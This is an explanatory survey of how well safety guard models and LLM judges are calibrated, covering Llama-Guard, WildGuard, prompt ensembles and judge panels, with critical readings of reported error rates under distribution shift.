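Guard models' calibration on replies depended on which chatbot had written them. The first version of Llama-Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Its developers had trained it on replies from Llama models, which may explain the difference. Some of the ten groups of replies were probably small, and small samples inflate ECE, so part of the range may be due to chance. Still, a guard model's calibration is likely to change when a company replaces its chatbot.

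Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and had Llama-Guard judge the blank replies. It gave "safe" an average probability of 62% when the user's message was safe and 29% when it was unsafe. Llama-Guard was partly judging the message instead of only the reply, which may be one cause of its miscalibration.

Temperature scaling fitted on one collection did little to improve calibration on others. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but its average ECE on the six other collections of users' messages fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. For MD-Judge, the temperature from XSTest raised the average ECE on replies from 11.4% to 14.5%.

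They also tried contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labels. It divides the probability the guard gives each verdict on a message by the probability it gives the same verdict on a blank message. Llama-Guard gives a blank message 0.755 for "safe" and 0.245 for "unsafe". A message with 0.40 for "unsafe" then gets 0.40/0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.67 for "unsafe".

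One correction divides a guard model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" by those it gives a blank message, then rescales them to sum to 1. This lowered Llama-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on messages from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. A blank message is safe, and WildGuard gives that label a probability of 99.5%, but the method assumes that an unbiased guard would give both labels equal probability. It therefore turns a probability of 0.01 for "unsafe" into 0.67.

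### Newer measurements

On Hu's items, excluding one collection about everyday morality, four guard models from 2024 had average expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.076 and 0.178. The general-purpose models averaged 0.205. Training for the two best-calibrated guard models included related data. Without those overlaps, the guard models averaged 0.13.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a newer guard that predicts a verdict token, and 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard. They argue that training on a single verdict token lets a guard rely on a few striking phrases and become overconfident. Their guard instead estimates how probable the text is under each label, by hiding some of the words and measuring how well the model can fill them in. Its score is

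s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

and, if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A text that is three times as probable under "unsafe" gets 0.75, but only 0.14 after correction for a base rate of 5%.

Reasoning before a verdict can make token weights useless as probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the token weights were at 0 or 1. This guard writes its verdict after the reasoning that leads to it, so the token weight probably measures only how well the verdict matches that reasoning. Because nearly all the scores are tied, no threshold can be fine-tuned. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning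 guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

Averaging repeated runs improves calibration somewhat. In *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether each remark in about 600 transcripts expressed an intent, such as a question or a complaint. They ran one prompt up to 30 times and used the share of yes answers as the score. The expected calibration error (ECE), computed over five bins, fell from 0.22 with one run to 0.17 with 30, though not steadily.

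As with adding members to an ensemble, repetition averages out random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a fraction q of all possible runs would call a post harmful, while its true probability of harm is r. With N independent runs, the expected squared error of the vote share is

q(1 − q)/N + (q − r)²

If the model misreads a dialect, q might be 0.90 and r 0.60. The expected squared error is then 0.18 with one run, 0.108 with five and 0.093 with 30. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.09.

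Liu, Kong and colleagues argue that labelling errors cluster within dialogues, because a model has to guess throughout any dialogue that involves a situation its prompt doesn't mention. They therefore train a smaller model on comparisons within a dialogue. If every score in a dialogue is 0.20 too high, two remarks that should score 0.70 and 0.30 get 0.90 and 0.50, but the difference of 0.40 is still right. These comparisons help the smaller model rank remarks within a dialogue, but they don't show what the probabilities should be.

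### Different prompts, combined and recalibrated

Varying the prompt can remove errors caused by one particular wording. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, used this approach to find factual errors in summaries. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several prompts, some of them deliberately strict, and recorded a yes or no from each. A second model combined the answers into a probability, which they then recalibrated. They tried many ways to combine the answers, including logistic regression, random forests and LabelModel, which estimates each prompt's reliability from its agreement with the others.

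The test is unusually relevant to distribution shift, because Chandler and colleagues fitted both the combining method and the recalibration map on other collections than the one they tested on. With nine prompts, Platt scaling cut LabelModel's ECE on one collection of news summaries from 22.8% to 5.3%. Their fuller comparison covers four collections and 14 combining methods:

| Test collection | LabelModel's ECE, raw | LabelModel's ECE, Platt scaling | Methods that Platt scaling made worse |
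|---|---|---|---|
| News (AggreFact-XSUM) | 14.7% | 4.1% | 0 of 14 |
| News (AggreFact-CNN/DM) | 15.9% | 8.5% | 6 of 14 |
| Meetings (TofuEval) | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6 of 14 |
| Media interviews (TofuEval) | 11.8% | 14.9% | 10 of 14 |

Platt scaling worked well on the first collection and did more harm than good on the last. Some of the collections are small, so individual ECEs are uncertain. Still, a platform that saw only the news results would have expected the map to work on interviews too. Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks gave the same mixed results for single judges.

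Thresholds also transferred poorly between collections. Chandler and colleagues tested five older detectors of factual errors and found that their best thresholds varied widely from one collection to another. The detectors were substantially less accurate when their thresholds were chosen on other collections than when they were chosen on the test collection. Earlier studies had tuned thresholds on a labelled part of the test collection, which a platform facing new content cannot do.

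### Panels of different models

Judgments from one model share its blind spots even when the prompts differ, so a panel of different models should have less bias in common. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for keeping nearly all the judges and recalibrating their combined score, rather than following the usual advice to keep only the most accurate ones.

A weak judge can add information even if it never changes which answer is more probable. Suppose half of all posts are harmful, and two judges make independent errors. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, on harmful and harmless posts alike. When the stronger judge labels a post harmful, the odds that it is harmful are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the weaker judge agrees, the odds rise to 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 0.86. If it disagrees, they fall to 4/1.5 = 2.67 to 1, or 0.73. The more probable answer still matches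 the stronger judge's label, so accuracy stays at 80%. But a platform that removes posts at a threshold of 0.75 now leaves up those on which the judges disagree. The expected Brier score also improves slightly, from 0.160 to 0.156.

Even a judge that is usually wrong can help. If it is right only 30% of the time, reversing its votes makes it right 70% of the time. Li proves that with independent errors and equally common answers, the best weighted vote has an error rate of at most

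½ × Π 2√(aₖ(1 − aₖ))

where aₖ is the accuracy of judge k and Π denotes the product over all judges. A judge with an accuracy of 0.30 or 0.70 multiplies this limit by 0.92, one at 0.60 by 0.98, and one at 0.50 by 1, which is no help at all.

Li also proves that an extra judge cannot raise the lowest achievable Brier score or log-loss, because someone who knows the true frequency for every combination of votes can always ignore the new judge. This second result holds even when judges share errors, but in practice the frequencies have to be estimated from a limited number of labels.

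In the experiments, judges chose the better of two answers in four collections. Li weighted each judge by ln((correct + 1)/(wrong + 1)), counted on the calibration data. A judge that was right on 70 of 100 pairs gets a weight of 0.83, and one that was right on 30 gets −0.83. A recalibration curve with three fitted parameters followed. Li repeated this over 100 random splits, with half the pairs for calibration and half for testing:

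| Collection | Pairs | Judges | Log-loss, all judges | Log-loss, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also beat the best three judges in all four collections and the best ten in three of them. On LLMBar, where two judges were right less than half the time, the best ten did very slightly better. A method that removed judges one at a time matched the full panel but kept most of the judges, for example 158 of 174. On JudgeBench, keeping only one judge from each model family raised the log-loss from 0.016 to 0.019. Li still advises removing judges whose answers are often unreadable or that are reliably worse than chance.

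The recalibrated results are too good to trust. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs, and recalibrating the vote share raised this to 100%. Such a jump is very unlikely on a hard test, because recalibration adds no information about individual pairs. The most likely explanation is that nearly every pair had the label 1, perhaps because the data recorded whether a judge was right instead of which answer it chose. A curve that always predicts 1 would then be right on nearly every pair. This would also explain why very flexible curves, which should do badly on new pairs if they overfit, reached the lowest log-loss that Li's limits on the probabilities allow.

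If that is what happened, the log-losses in the table measure how close each fitted curve came to always predicting yes, so they cannot show which panel is better. The smaller panel scored better before recalibration, and those scores do not have this problem because the weighting treats both answers alike. On JudgeBench, the best three judges had an accuracy of 80.3% and a log-loss of 0.50, compared with 73.9% and 1.22 for all 38. Always giving a probability of 0.50 would produce a log-loss of 0.69, so the full panel was severely overconfident, probably because the weighting counts shared mistakes as independent evidence. The theory still supports keeping weak judges when a platform can recalibrate well, but the experiment needs repeating with the order of the answers randomised in the labels.

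Li did not test the panels on new kinds of content. The closest test split the pairs into easy and hard. Recalibrating on hard pairs lowered the log-loss on easy pairs to 0.075, but recalibrating on easy pairs lowered it on hard pairs only to 0.49. The labels may have distorted these figures too.

A shift could be particularly harmful to a panel that reverses the votes of judges that are usually wrong. If a judge was right on 30% of old posts, the platform reverses its votes. If the same judge is right on 60% of posts in new slang, its reversed votes are wrong on 60% of those posts. Each extra judge adds another weight that can become outdated.

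### Low calibration error on familiar data

Recalibration looks much more reliable when the test data resemble the calibration data. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items, which reduced the ECE of token weights on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9.0 changes a token weight of 0.999 to 0.68.

Both halves contained items from all seven collections, so the test didn't include unfamiliar content. Before recalibration, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.04 on one collection and 0.45 on another, so a temperature fitted on only one of them could be quite wrong for the other.

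*IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) reports an even lower ECE. It tests whether GPT-4o-mini can detect translations that change the meaning of technical requirements, such as "milliseconds" becoming "microseconds". The main test used requirements generated from templates, but Ahir measured calibration on 700 pairs of ordinary sentences in seven languages. Five versions of the detector had raw ECEs of 0.12 to 0.46, and Platt scaling reduced all of them to below 0.02.

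On these sentence pairs, however, the detectors were right only 51% to 53% of the time. Recalibration may simply have moved all their scores close to the base rate, as with the useless filter that gives every post a score of 0.05. So the low ECE is weak evidence that the scores could help anyone choose which translations to check.

Ahir may also have fitted and tested the maps on the same pairs, since isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.000 for all five versions. Even a perfectly calibrated detector that gave every pair a probability of 0.50 would have an average ECE of about 0.015 on 700 new pairs by chance alone.

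Measuring calibration on the template-generated requirements would not have tested new content either, because sentences from the same templates contain the same kinds of numbers, units and conditions. A stronger test would be to fit the calibration map on some subjects or sources and measure the error on others, as Chandler and colleagues did when Platt scaling failed on the media interviews.
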